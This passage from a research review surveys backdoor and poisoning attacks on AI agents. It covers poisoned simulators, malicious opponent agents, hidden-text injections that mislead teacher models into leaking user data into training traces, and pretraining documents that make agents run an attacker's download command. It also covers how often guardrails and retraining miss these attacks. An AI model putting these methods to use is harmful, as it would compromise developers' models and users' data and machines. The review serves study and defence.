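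The random actions could give the attack away, because they come only after the agent has seen one particular shape and ignored it. But someone would have to look for that pattern in the data, and large training jobs may run thousands of simulations at once. Tampering with rewards is easier to catch because the user can recalculate a reward, which is a single number. Rathbun and colleagues didn't test whether developers or detection software would miss a disguised version of Daze, so this part of their case rests on argument alone.

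Many existing detectors look for unusual rewards, but under Daze the rewards are genuine. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) look at the agent's behaviour instead. They found that a backdoor slightly distorts the probabilities an agent assigns to its actions, even when no trigger is present. Their detector scores how far these probabilities depart from the average in clean runs, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 95% of clean-run scores.

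A victim of Daze has no clean runs for comparison if the malicious simulator is the only one available. Agents trained in it would all tend to have the backdoor, so a detector calibrated on them would treat the distorted behaviour as normal. A simulator from an independent source would provide a baseline, but a user who had one might not have needed the malicious simulator.

### When the poisoned part is another agent

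Many agents learn by playing against other agents, which developers often download already trained. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (*Fox in the Henhouse*, 2025) used one of these opponents to plant a backdoor. Their attack, SCAB ("supply-chain backdoor"), needs even less access than Daze. The malicious agent sees only what any player would see and makes only legal moves. It cannot alter the victim's observations, actions or rewards.

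Daze punishes the victim for ignoring the trigger, whereas SCAB rewards it for responding. SCAB's malicious agent normally plays to win, but it occasionally performs the trigger, which was a pause of four moves in the main experiments. If the victim responds with the sequence of moves the attacker wants, such as a pause of its own, the malicious agent starts losing on purpose. The victim then wins real points and learns to repeat the response. Later, any opponent who knows the trigger can pause and make the victim stand still.

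Liu and colleagues tested SCAB on Pong, Boxing and Surround, with a 3% probability of starting the trigger. The success rate exceeded 90% in only one of twelve combinations of game, training algorithm and neural network, and it was as low as 31% in Pong. Networks with a longer memory were more vulnerable in every game, probably because the reward for responding to the trigger is delayed. The highest success rate was 91.3%, in Boxing, where the victim's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when its opponent spent 30% of the time on the trigger. BACKDOORL, an earlier attack that builds the victim's policy directly, had a success rate of 93.6% in the same setting.

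Further training against honest opponents did little to remove the backdoor. In Surround, 128,000 extra steps reduced the attack's success rate from 83% to 70%. The attack leaves some traces. In one version of Pong, the victim's average score during training was 15.8, compared with 19.4 without the attack, though a developer would need a clean training run to notice the difference. The malicious agent also needs code beyond a plain neural network to keep track of its score and switch between styles of play, and finding that code in a downloaded agent could reveal the attack.

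Suppliers of other training components could plant backdoors too. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2026), Vyas, Caron and colleagues hid a backdoor in one such component, and it survived a complete retraining of the model. Replacing a suspicious agent with a newly trained one therefore does not always remove the backdoor.

### Purchased environments for language models

A malicious supplier of training environments for language-model agents could have more power than Daze assumes, because a supplier who also provides the grader could change the scores directly. A laboratory that wrote its own graders would still depend on the environment, because graders usually check the state at the end of an episode. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) gives two examples, running tests on the final code and comparing a database with its intended state. If the environment sabotaged the agent's actions,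 the end state would be wrong, and the laboratory's grader, working correctly, would give a low score, as the user's reward code does under Daze.

Several laboratories may also train on the same poisoned environment, because exclusive environments cost four to five times as much as shared ones, according to two founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed. Buyers' checks for models that score well without doing the task would not expose a Daze-like environment, where models earn high scores by doing the task. Buyers might also mistake occasional sabotage for poor workmanship, because many imitation websites are full of bugs, as one researcher complained.

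It is much less certain that Daze itself would work on a language model. An Atari agent has a short list of moves and soon tries the target action by chance. A language-model agent writes its actions as text and might never produce the attacker's command, and then training would have nothing to reinforce. The agent can also read the record of its run and might notice that its commands had the wrong effects. An attacker would probably do better with a target action that agents already take fairly often, such as skipping a check.

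No published experiment seems to have tested a poisoned simulator in the reinforcement learning of a language-model agent. The closest result is in *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which poisoned the training prompts but not the grader. It attached harmful requests to maths, science and coding problems, and arranged the prompts so that refusing the request also meant leaving the problem unsolved. The grader therefore rewarded only attempts that complied with the request. As in Daze, the attacker controls the training situation but does not change the victim's scoring.

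About 200 such prompts, roughly 2% of the training data, were enough. Across five models of up to 14 billion parameters, the rate of harmful answers with the trigger present rose from 9–25% to about 60–76%, while performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. The attack also dealt with the problem of exploration, because the models already gave harmful answers occasionally and training amplified that tendency. But the poison was in a fixed set of prompts, and the models learned to answer harmful questions rather than to take harmful actions in a simulated world.

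Other studies each cover part of this route. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) used false rewards from a grader to misalign a model, which is the attack open to a vendor who supplies the grader. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) showed that a trigger anywhere in a coding agent's context can make it issue a tool call of the attacker's choice, but they planted this backdoor through supervised fine-tuning on poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned an environment, but their student models learned by imitation instead of reinforcement.

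## Hostile pages and tools met while training data is collected

An attacker who can't reach a developer's training data may still be able to mislead the teacher model that produces it. Boisvert and colleagues tested this attack from end to end. In *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, Boisvert, Puri and Drouin compare it to poisoning a farm's soil so that a trusted farmhand unknowingly harvests contaminated wheat. An earlier workshop paper, *Silent Sabotage*, planted backdoors by modifying 5% of the collected traces. In the later attack, the attacker changes only what the teacher sees, and the traces remain a true record of what the teacher did.

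### From a hostile page to a training example

Boisvert and colleagues collected web traces by following the method in *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). NNetNav starts with the actions and finds a task to fit them, whereas many methods give the teacher a task and record how it carries it out. The teacher explores a website in the role of an invented user. Every four steps, a labelling model writes an instruction that would explain the run so far, such as finding the cheapest lamp with good reviews, and a judge model scores the fit as 0 or 1. If the score is 0, the method abandons the run. Otherwise it stores the run so far as a demonstration, and the teacher keeps exploring for up to 40 steps. Because exploration involves detours, a model then goes through each stored run and, given the instruction, picks a new action for every observation.

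Hidden text on the lamp page could lead the teacher to send the user's request to the seller's server. These checks are unlikely to catch the leak. The labeller and the judge work from short descriptions of how the page changed after each action, and a message to an outside server need not change the page. The model that rewrites the actions reads the same page as the teacher, so the hidden text can mislead it too.

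Developers also collect such data on the live web. Murty and colleagues gathered 4,695 demonstrations from copies of websites and 5,577 from 15 live ones, including Amazon, GitHub and Hugging Face, where outsiders write much of the content.

Boisvert and colleagues write the poisoned observation as

o† = (o, t, j),

where *o* is the ordinary content of the page or tool result, *t* is the trigger and *j* is the injection, meaning instructions addressed to the teacher. The attacker chooses *j* so that the teacher, on seeing o†, very probably takes the malicious action a†. The pair (o†, a†) then enters the training data. In direct poisoning, the attacker writes the pair and needs no injection, because there is no teacher to persuade.

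Syros and colleagues explain that conventional fine-tuning scores a model only on the agent's own turns and uses the observations as context. The student therefore learns to respond to the seller's text, not to write it. So if a developer deleted the injected instructions from a trace but left the action in place, the student would learn to leak data whenever it saw the harmless-looking trigger.

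### The two experiments

In the τ-Bench benchmark, an agent serves an online shop's customers, calling tools to look up or change their orders. Boisvert and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-72B as the teacher and GPT-4o to play the customers. The teacher attempted 500 training tasks ten times each, and the researchers kept only the successful runs, about 4,000. The attacker controlled one tool, which looked like a routine compliance logger. Its results included instructions to send the customer's personal details to an outside server and then continue the task. The customer still got what they had asked for, so filtering for successful runs would not remove the trace. The training set contained 200 poisoned samples.

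WebArena consists of working copies of several websites, including a shop and a forum. The attacker hid instructions in the pages to send the user's goal to an outside address, presented as a step agents had to complete before they could use the site. After two rounds of filtering, 1,242 poisoned samples remained among about 54,000. This count is not directly comparable with the one for τ-Bench, because each WebArena sample is a single step of a run and each τ-Bench sample is a whole conversation.

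| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Poisoned share of training data | 5% | 2.3% |
| Attack success before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
| Task success before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |

Boisvert and colleagues emphasise the last two rows. A developer would see that the model had become much better at its job, and might choose the compromised model for that reason. But the improvement is measured against a model that had no fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that the poison helped. On τ-Bench, the same model trained on clean traces completed 41.7% of tasks, which is within the margin of error of the poisoned student's 43.8%. On the web, Murty and colleagues' cleanly trained Llama-3.1-8B completed 16.3% of the full WebArena benchmark, and the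 poisoned student completed 16.3% of a smaller selection from it. These results suggest that the poison did little or no harm to the student's performance, which is enough to hide it from a developer who has no clean copy to compare.

Training that plants a backdoor can also improve an agent if the poisoned examples teach something useful. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor that needs several triggers in a fixed order, the first in the user's request and the others in what the agent then observes. Their data included broken and jumbled trigger sequences, after which the agent had to step back and return to its task. This also taught it to recover from distracting pages, and its ordinary performance held up or improved. The attack succeeded almost every time on a simulated shop. However, the attacker here supplies the finished agent and controls all of its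 training, which is far more than a hostile website's owner can do.

### Is it only prompt injection?

At the collection stage, this is an ordinary indirect prompt injection against the teacher, and a developer with a reliable defence against those would never collect the poisoned trace. Unlike a one-off injection, however, it also makes the next model, the student, more vulnerable to the injected text. The table shows attack success rates for the same models before and after fine-tuning. On τ-Bench, the injected text worked about one time in six before fine-tuning and every time after the student had learned from 200 poisoned samples.

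The experiments don't test the whole theory, though. In the notation, the trigger *t* and the injection *j* are separate, and the attacker hopes that *t* alone will later be enough. In the experiments, the trigger was the injection itself, which the student saw again at test time. The results therefore show that training on a teacher's mistakes can make a student far more obedient to a particular injection, but not that a hostile page can teach a student to obey a harmless-looking phrase. A direct test would show the teacher both *t* and *j*, then show the student only *t*.

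Boisvert and colleagues' direct-poisoning runs provide indirect support. The trigger was harmless text containing no instructions, and students learned to leak data when they saw it. There is no obvious reason why students would learn less from the same pairs if a misled teacher had produced them, but this is an inference.

The untrained student is also a weak baseline. Before fine-tuning, the web student completed only 0.6% of its tasks, so some of the rise from 41% to 91.65% could come from the student becoming more competent in general. A student trained on clean traces and then shown the same injected text would be a better baseline.

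Two methods from 2026 use the same mechanism for defense. *RAISED* (2026) places injections in tool outputs and trains the model to act as it would have acted without them. *CoDeL* (2026) starts from hijacked traces. It keeps each trace up to the point where it departs from a clean run of the same task, replaces the bad step with the legitimate one, and appends the rest of the clean run. Both methods show the student hostile text followed by the right action. The effect of training therefore depends on the action that follows the text, and a developer who could identify hijacked traces could turn them into useful training data. Both methods need a clean run to copy from, and a developer who doesn't know that a page was hostile may not have one.

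### How many poisoned samples it takes

The best evidence on how the number of poisoned samples affects the attack comes from the direct-poisoning runs, in which Boisvert and colleagues could set that number exactly. On τ-Bench, the trigger was a privacy notice attached to a customer's record, and the malicious action was to send the record to an outside address. On the web, the trigger was a hidden passage about website accessibility, and the malicious action was to leak the user's goal.

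| Benchmark | Poisoned samples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | no effect |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 1% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 97% |
| WebArena | 225 | smallest number with any effect |
| WebArena | 454 | 99% |

On τ-Bench, 20 more samples turned a failed attack into an almost certain one. An attacker who falls just short gains almost nothing, so a defender doesn't have to remove every poisoned sample. In their plain-language account, Boisvert and colleagues make the much-repeated claim that poisoning as few as 2% of the traces gave more than 80% attack success. This fits the web results but not τ-Bench, where poisoning 2% of the data, or 80 samples, had hardly any effect.

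Thresholds like these may not carry over to other datasets, because the effect of poisoning also depends on the clean samples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked when 30% were poisoned and vanished when none or all of them were.

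Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If the trigger appears in every example, nothing in the data shows that the trigger matters, so training tends to link the new behaviour to the task as a whole. Adding clean examples of the same task without the trigger makes it possible to learn that the behaviour depends on the trigger. They also found that a minimum number of poisoned examples was necessary, however much clean data they added.

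Poisoned agent traces differ from the German example because the student is trained on the malicious action itself. Boisvert and colleagues got 100% attack success even when half the samples were poisoned, so their attack hardly depends on diluting the poison with clean data. Still, a developer can't assume that mixing a suspect batch of traces into a large clean collection will make it safe. A trial run on the suspect batch alone could also miss a backdoor that would appear in the full mixture.

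### Model size, new tasks and other triggers

The larger of two student models was easier to poison. Boisvert and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on directly poisoned traces from τ-Bench's retail shop. They tested the models on new retail tasks and then on airline customer service, which was not in the training data. The table shows the attack success rates.

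| Poisoned share | 3B, retail | 7B, retail | 3B, airline | 7B, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 99.7% | 1% | 82% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 100% | 37% | 91% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 55% | 98% |

At the lowest dose, the smaller model learned the backdoor about half the time in the shop and almost never repeated it at the airline. The larger model carried it over to the airline in most cases. More capable models may generalise malicious rules better, as they do useful ones. But two sizes from one model family aren't enough to establish a trend, and both are much smaller than leading models.

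The trigger's wording seems to matter little as long as the student can recognise it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with the original study, tested more kinds of trigger, including the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. It paired these with actions such as deleting files, changing a password or transferring money. With suitable training settings, the backdoored agents performed the malicious action in nearly 100% of runs with the trigger and in none without it.

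Some of these triggers need no hostile text at the time of the attack. For example, a user would set off the backdoor by writing in French or living in a certain city. A filter that searches web pages for suspicious instructions would miss such a trigger, because it would be in the user's own request or profile.

Installing such a backdoor without breaking the agent depends on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Huang and colleagues found that too low a rate left the model without the backdoor, and too high a rate ruined the model. In six of their configurations, the attack succeeded 100% of the time but the agent completed at most 8% of ordinary tasks, which any developer would notice. The owner of a hostile page doesn't choose the learning rate, so the attack depends on whether the settings a developer picks for ordinary reasons also suit the backdoor.

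### Clean training afterwards

A developer may unknowingly download a backdoored model and then fine-tune it on clean data. Boisvert and colleagues simulated this with student models whose training data was half poisoned. They then trained the models further on up to 5,000 clean samples, but the attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and near 100% on WebArena. Li and colleagues report that retraining on clean data also barely reduced the success rate of BadAgent, one of the earliest backdoor attacks on language-model agents.

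However, the τ-Bench retraining was light. Its learning rate was a tenth of the one used to install the backdoor. Only 70 of the clean samples came from τ-Bench's airline tasks, and the rest came from a general collection of tool calls. The starting models had also learned from far more poisoned data than a hostile website is likely to supply. The experiments show that a heavily implanted backdoor survives light retraining, but not whether a weaker one would survive more thorough retraining.

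Huang and colleagues tried a more deliberate way to remove hidden backdoors. A developer can't train away a trigger they don't know, but they can install a second backdoor and then train that one away, hoping to remove the hidden one too. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, installing the known backdoor erased about 56% of the hidden ones. Others survived in full or in part, and in some models the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action.

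Training away the known backdoor then removed most of the hidden backdoors that remained. In one version of this step, the agent learned to do the user's task despite seeing the known trigger, and the hidden backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other version, the agent learned to announce the known trigger and refuse the malicious action, and the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

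An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several at once. With up to four planted, the developer's own backdoor erased only about 36% of them. But when Huang and colleagues trained away one of the planted backdoors directly, 52 of 60 measurements on the others also fell below 5%.

Clean-up would probably be harder in practice than in this experiment, because the malicious traces included a phrase that a real attacker would have no reason to use. In every such trace, the agent first announced that it had detected a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared the same announcement. Hidden backdoors never survived intact when the developer's own backdoor used the same type of trigger, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the shared phrase. They also found traces of the old trigger in the model's internal activity after its behaviour had returned to normal. They tested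 only one model on one benchmark, but their results are evidence against the view that agent backdoors are practically permanent.

### What screening leaves behind

It would be simpler to remove the poisoned traces before training, but filters can miss them. A survey by Li and colleagues reports that when traces were poisoned during collection, mainstream safety tools classified every poisoned sample as benign. Boisvert and colleagues later got more mixed results by screening their data with guardrail models, which are language models that flag unsafe text. One of these models caught 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned web samples.

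At that rate, about 381 samples would remain, though Boisvert and colleagues report 372. Both numbers fall between the two web thresholds of 225 samples, where the attack first had an effect, and 454, where it succeeded 99% of the time. The filter would probably have weakened the attack without stopping it. This estimate is rough because the thresholds come from runs that used a harmless passage as the trigger. An injection might need fewer samples, since the untrained student already followed it 41% of the time.

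On τ-Bench, the filter missed 158 of the 200 poisoned samples, well above the 100 that gave 97% attack success. It also flagged about half of the 3,800 clean samples. Discarding everything it flagged would raise the poisoned share of the data from 5% to nearly 8%, while discarding data at random would leave it at about 5%.

Boisvert and colleagues argue that guardrails fail because they check text or actions in isolation. A call that sends a customer's details to a server may be a legitimate part of the job, and only the rest of the conversation shows whether anyone asked for it. The web injection probably stood out more because it was long, repetitive and openly addressed to AI agents. This would also explain why a filter could catch most of it. A more discreet injection might be harder to detect.

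A screening tool that reads the whole trace has more evidence to use. *AgentDrift* (2026) provides hijacked traces with a label on every step, so that researchers can test whether a detector finds the point where the agent went wrong. The detector sees the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and can look up the user's identity, organisation and contacts. With that information, it could detect that a customer's record was sent to an address with no connection to the shop.

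### Catching the leak in use

A developer who misses the poisoned traces can still try to stop the finished agent when it leaks data. Boisvert and colleagues ran two guardrails, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, alongside their students and ended the task whenever one raised an alarm. On τ-Bench, the attack still succeeded every time with either guardrail. On the web, LlamaFirewall reduced attack success from 91.65% to 84.55%, and Granite Guardian made no useful difference.

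They also asked three versions of GPT-5 to judge the actions of backdoored agents. The table shows the share of malicious actions each version caught and the share of harmless actions it wrongly flagged.

| Judge | WebArena, caught | WebArena, false alarms | τ-Bench, caught | τ-Bench, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89% | 0% | 88% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 0% | 23% | 34% |

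GPT-5 mini worked very well as a detector on the web, but on τ-Bench it missed every attack and flagged most of the harmless actions. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference to context, because a tool call that leaks data looks much like a proper one. The judges' instructions may also have contributed. The web instructions listed attempts to send data out among the dangers to look for. The τ-Bench instructions had a shorter list that omitted this, although sending data out was the attack. The τ-Bench figures are therefore weak evidence about what a well-instructed judge could do.

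A method called Watch the Weights looks for unusual activity inside the model instead of reading its output. It caught every attack on both benchmarks, but it also flagged 97% of the benign tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena. Boisvert and colleagues trace the τ-Bench false alarms to the data that defined normal behaviour, which came mostly from a general tool-use collection, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal.

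Boisvert and colleagues write in their conference abstract that four guardrail models and one weight-based defence fail to detect or prevent the attack. That is fair for τ-Bench but too pessimistic for the web, where one filter caught over two-thirds of the poisoned samples before training and GPT-5 mini, used as a judge, recognised all the malicious actions afterwards. Running such a judge on every action costs money, but a developer could run it only on actions that send data outside.

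### Other agents and stronger teachers

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment with a misled teacher. In the closest follow-up, Huang and colleagues inserted malicious actions directly into their traces. The evidence for the central result therefore comes from one research team's tests on two benchmarks.

The web attack also needed a convenient way to send data out. Boisvert and colleagues gave the agent an action that can call any web address with any content, because they considered it natural for a web agent. Without this action, an agent would have to leak the user's goal another way, such as by typing it into a form, and a student might learn that less easily.

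Boisvert and colleagues trained their students only by supervised fine-tuning, whereas many developers follow it with reinforcement learning. They expect the backdoor to survive reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks, because a backdoored agent still finishes its tasks, but they didn't test this.

The τ-Bench teacher and both students date from 2024, and even the trained web student failed more than 80% of its tasks. A current teacher may well resist the same injection far more often, but it would have to resist nearly every time to stop the attack from working. If a hostile tool appeared in all 4,000 τ-Bench runs, a teacher that gave in once in 40 runs would still produce 100 poisoned samples, the number that was enough in the direct-poisoning test.

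## Poisoned text in a fixed training corpus

The hostile pages that Boisvert and colleagues planted can affect a student only if a teacher visits them and follows their instructions, but static dataset poisoning doesn't require this step. Its biggest target is the pretraining corpus, the collection of mostly web text on which a language model first learns to predict the next word. Developers then turn the model into a chatbot or an agent through several further stages, together called post-training.

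Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, found that poison can survive post-training in chatbots. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. An attack that makes the model produce gibberish lasted even at 0.001%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether planted documents could make an agent run a harmful command.

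### From planted documents to a command-line agent

The attacker in this experiment can only add documents to the corpus, up to 0.1% of its text. They don't know the model's design, the later training data or the format in which the finished agent will receive requests. They want the agent to respond to the trigger with a command that downloads a script from their server and runs it on the user's machine. The command is always the same, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, even after the agent is in use.

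Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. Each model read 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of FineWeb, a public corpus of filtered web pages, with the poison mixed in. The post-training was clean and had three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples taught the model to follow instructions and write terminal commands.
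2. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, used 9,369 pairs about safety.
3. Reinforcement learning used 200 terminal tasks with an automatic check of the result.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the poisoned text. They kept the trigger and the command fixed and varied the surrounding text across 20 technical domains, 500 topics in each, and dozens of styles, such as changelogs, manuals and forum answers. They did this so that the model would learn to link the trigger to the command in any setting.

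The researchers compared two designs. In the first, each document demonstrates the malicious behaviour through an invented conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Because an attacker can't know the agent's message format, they spread these conversations over 32 public formats and left out the one they would later use. In the second design, each document states the rule as a fact in ordinary technical writing, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair that mentions in passing that a certain file path now triggers the command.

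### Triggers that the victim supplies

One of the two triggers was a string of ten rare punctuation marks that never appears in ordinary text. The attacker has to plant this string where the agent will read it, such as on a web page, so the attack still needs some access to the agent's environment after deployment.

The other trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on the machines of Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, so an employee's own request could activate the backdoor. A filter couldn't remove the paths without making the agent useless for the job. The 4-billion-parameter model also responded to the general pattern, not just to memorised paths. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of requests with paths absent from the poison and 92.2% of requests with paths in it.

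### Results with 0.1% of the corpus poisoned

Hu and colleagues wrote about 1,000 new requests for each trigger and ran each request 32 times. They counted a request as a success if at least one of the 32 replies contained the command, because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The table shows these success rates for the documents that state the rule, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows the share of single attempts that succeeded at the end.

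| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Natural path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Natural path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Planted string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
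| Planted string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Planted string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more active. Before this stage, the model hadn't learned the agent's message format and seldom produced a usable command of any kind. The two later stages changed little, though reinforcement learning somewhat weakened the planted trigger.

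The single-attempt rates better reflect what one user would face. With the natural trigger, the largest model issued the command about half the time. With the planted string, it did so less than 2% of the time, and mostly on a minority of requests. In one run the single-attempt rate was 3.96%. If every request had carried that risk, 32 attempts per request would have produced the command at least once on about 73% of requests, but they did so on only 20%.

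The gap between the two triggers is partly due to how they were tested. The natural path appeared in requests to set up a machine. In the paper's example, the user asks for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a reasonable reply. The planted string appeared beside unrelated tasks, such as checking when files last changed, and the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command in either test, so the poison was clearly responsible for it. But Hu and colleagues don't report testing the same setup requests with another company's paths, so it is hard to tell how much of the 92.7% depends on the trigger and how much on the kind of request.

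The averages also hide large differences between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger, the final rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The highest rate for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 30.6%, exceeded the lowest of these. The average rises with model size for both triggers, but results from three sizes with this much variation are weak evidence for the prediction that much larger models will be at least as vulnerable.

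Ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor. On a standard set of terminal tasks without the trigger, the trained agents never issued the command. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

### Why stated rules may last better

Documents that demonstrated the behaviour barely worked. After all the training, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate was 3.2% with the natural trigger and 0.0% with the planted one. With documents that stated the rule, the rates were 92.7% and 10.5%. This is surprising, because the demonstrations look much more like what the agent later does.

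Hu and colleagues suggest that a poisoned demonstration teaches the agent a habit of replying in a certain way, which clean conversations in post-training can overwrite. In their account, a stated rule teaches something more like a belief about which command a situation calls for. Clean training shows the agent how to use a terminal but never contradicts that belief, so the agent can still act on it in formats that didn't appear in the poisoned text. Earlier work found that models can absorb false facts when fine-tuned on invented documents.

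They did not test this explanation directly. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the stated rules came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, and variety may help a backdoor generalise. Whatever the cause, the result is a problem for defenders, because a filter can look for chat transcripts that contain suspicious commands, but a rule in a changelog resembles many harmless documents about software.

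### How many documents an attacker needs

The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, using about 500,000 documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) had planted a simpler backdoor with only 250 documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough.

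The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'. The extra clean text should dilute the poison, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel out. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success of a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model. If this holds generally, poisoning gets easier as corpora grow, because the attacker has more places to put the same number of documents.

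The evidence from agents is less clear. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs, across all three model sizes, and the command never appeared after post-training. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of requests containing the planted string, and never on the same requests without it. The rate per attempt was 0.07%, or about one in 1,400, and the result comes from a single training run.

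Counting documents exaggerates the difference between the two studies. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the agent documents about 200, so 2,500 agent documents contain only slightly more text than 250 gibberish documents. Still, a specific command with an exact web address is probably harder to learn than gibberish, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison.

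A fixed number of poisoned documents also did not have a consistent effect on agents across model sizes. In single runs with the planted string, 50,000 documents gave a final rate of 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, each trained on a corpus suited to its size. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, since training runs varied so much even at the full dose. But these runs support neither a constant threshold nor a steady rise in vulnerability with model size.

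### Whether planted text reaches a corpus

Hu and colleagues added their documents to a corpus that someone else had already filtered, but a real attacker's text has to get through the filters first. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often comments posted on other people's websites would get through (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026). To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in archived pages and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

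In Common Crawl, the public web archive, 3.4% of pages had a comment section. An inserted comment survived the page's conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and the page then passed the filters for form, language and quality 5.5% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 0.13%, which is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3.

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. Most of these would have no comment section, and on the same figures an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments. Planting the 500,000 documents used in the main agent experiments would take nearly 13 million comments. Both comment counts are probably too low, because fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment sections accepted comments without an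 account, and the estimate leaves out moderators and spam filters. The test comments, at about 38 words, were also much shorter than the agent documents.

Someone who owns websites can plant text on them directly, without using comment sections. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material in Common Crawl from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. Planted text therefore reaches the raw material of training corpora, although in this case it is propaganda, not a backdoor.

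Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed most of the more artificial poison. An odd trigger string survived in 6.7% of documents and gibberish in 1.2%, but a plain claim that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would probably remove most planted strings of punctuation. A file path in a sentence about software might survive more often, but the command also has to survive with its web address intact, and neither study tested whether it does.

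Their own training experiments suggest that larger models are not always easier targets. They poisoned pretraining with claims that favoured one company over a rival, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the resulting bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend with commands. The two studies differ in the planted behaviour, the wording of the poison and the range of model sizes, so neither trend is a safe guide to the largest commercial models.

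### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

Some training sets can change after they are compiled. Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that anyone who controls a listed address can change what later developers receive. They call this split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the developer see different content at the same address.

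The easiest way to gain control of images in a dataset is to buy the lapsed web domains that hosted them. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. To check that people still download these datasets, the researchers bought some of the lapsed domains and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a local test with LAION-400M, 1,000 altered images were enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

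This kind of attack falls between poisoning a fixed corpus and poisoning a live environment. The attacker can change the page's content until it is downloaded, but the page only has to be there and doesn't have to persuade an agent to do anything.

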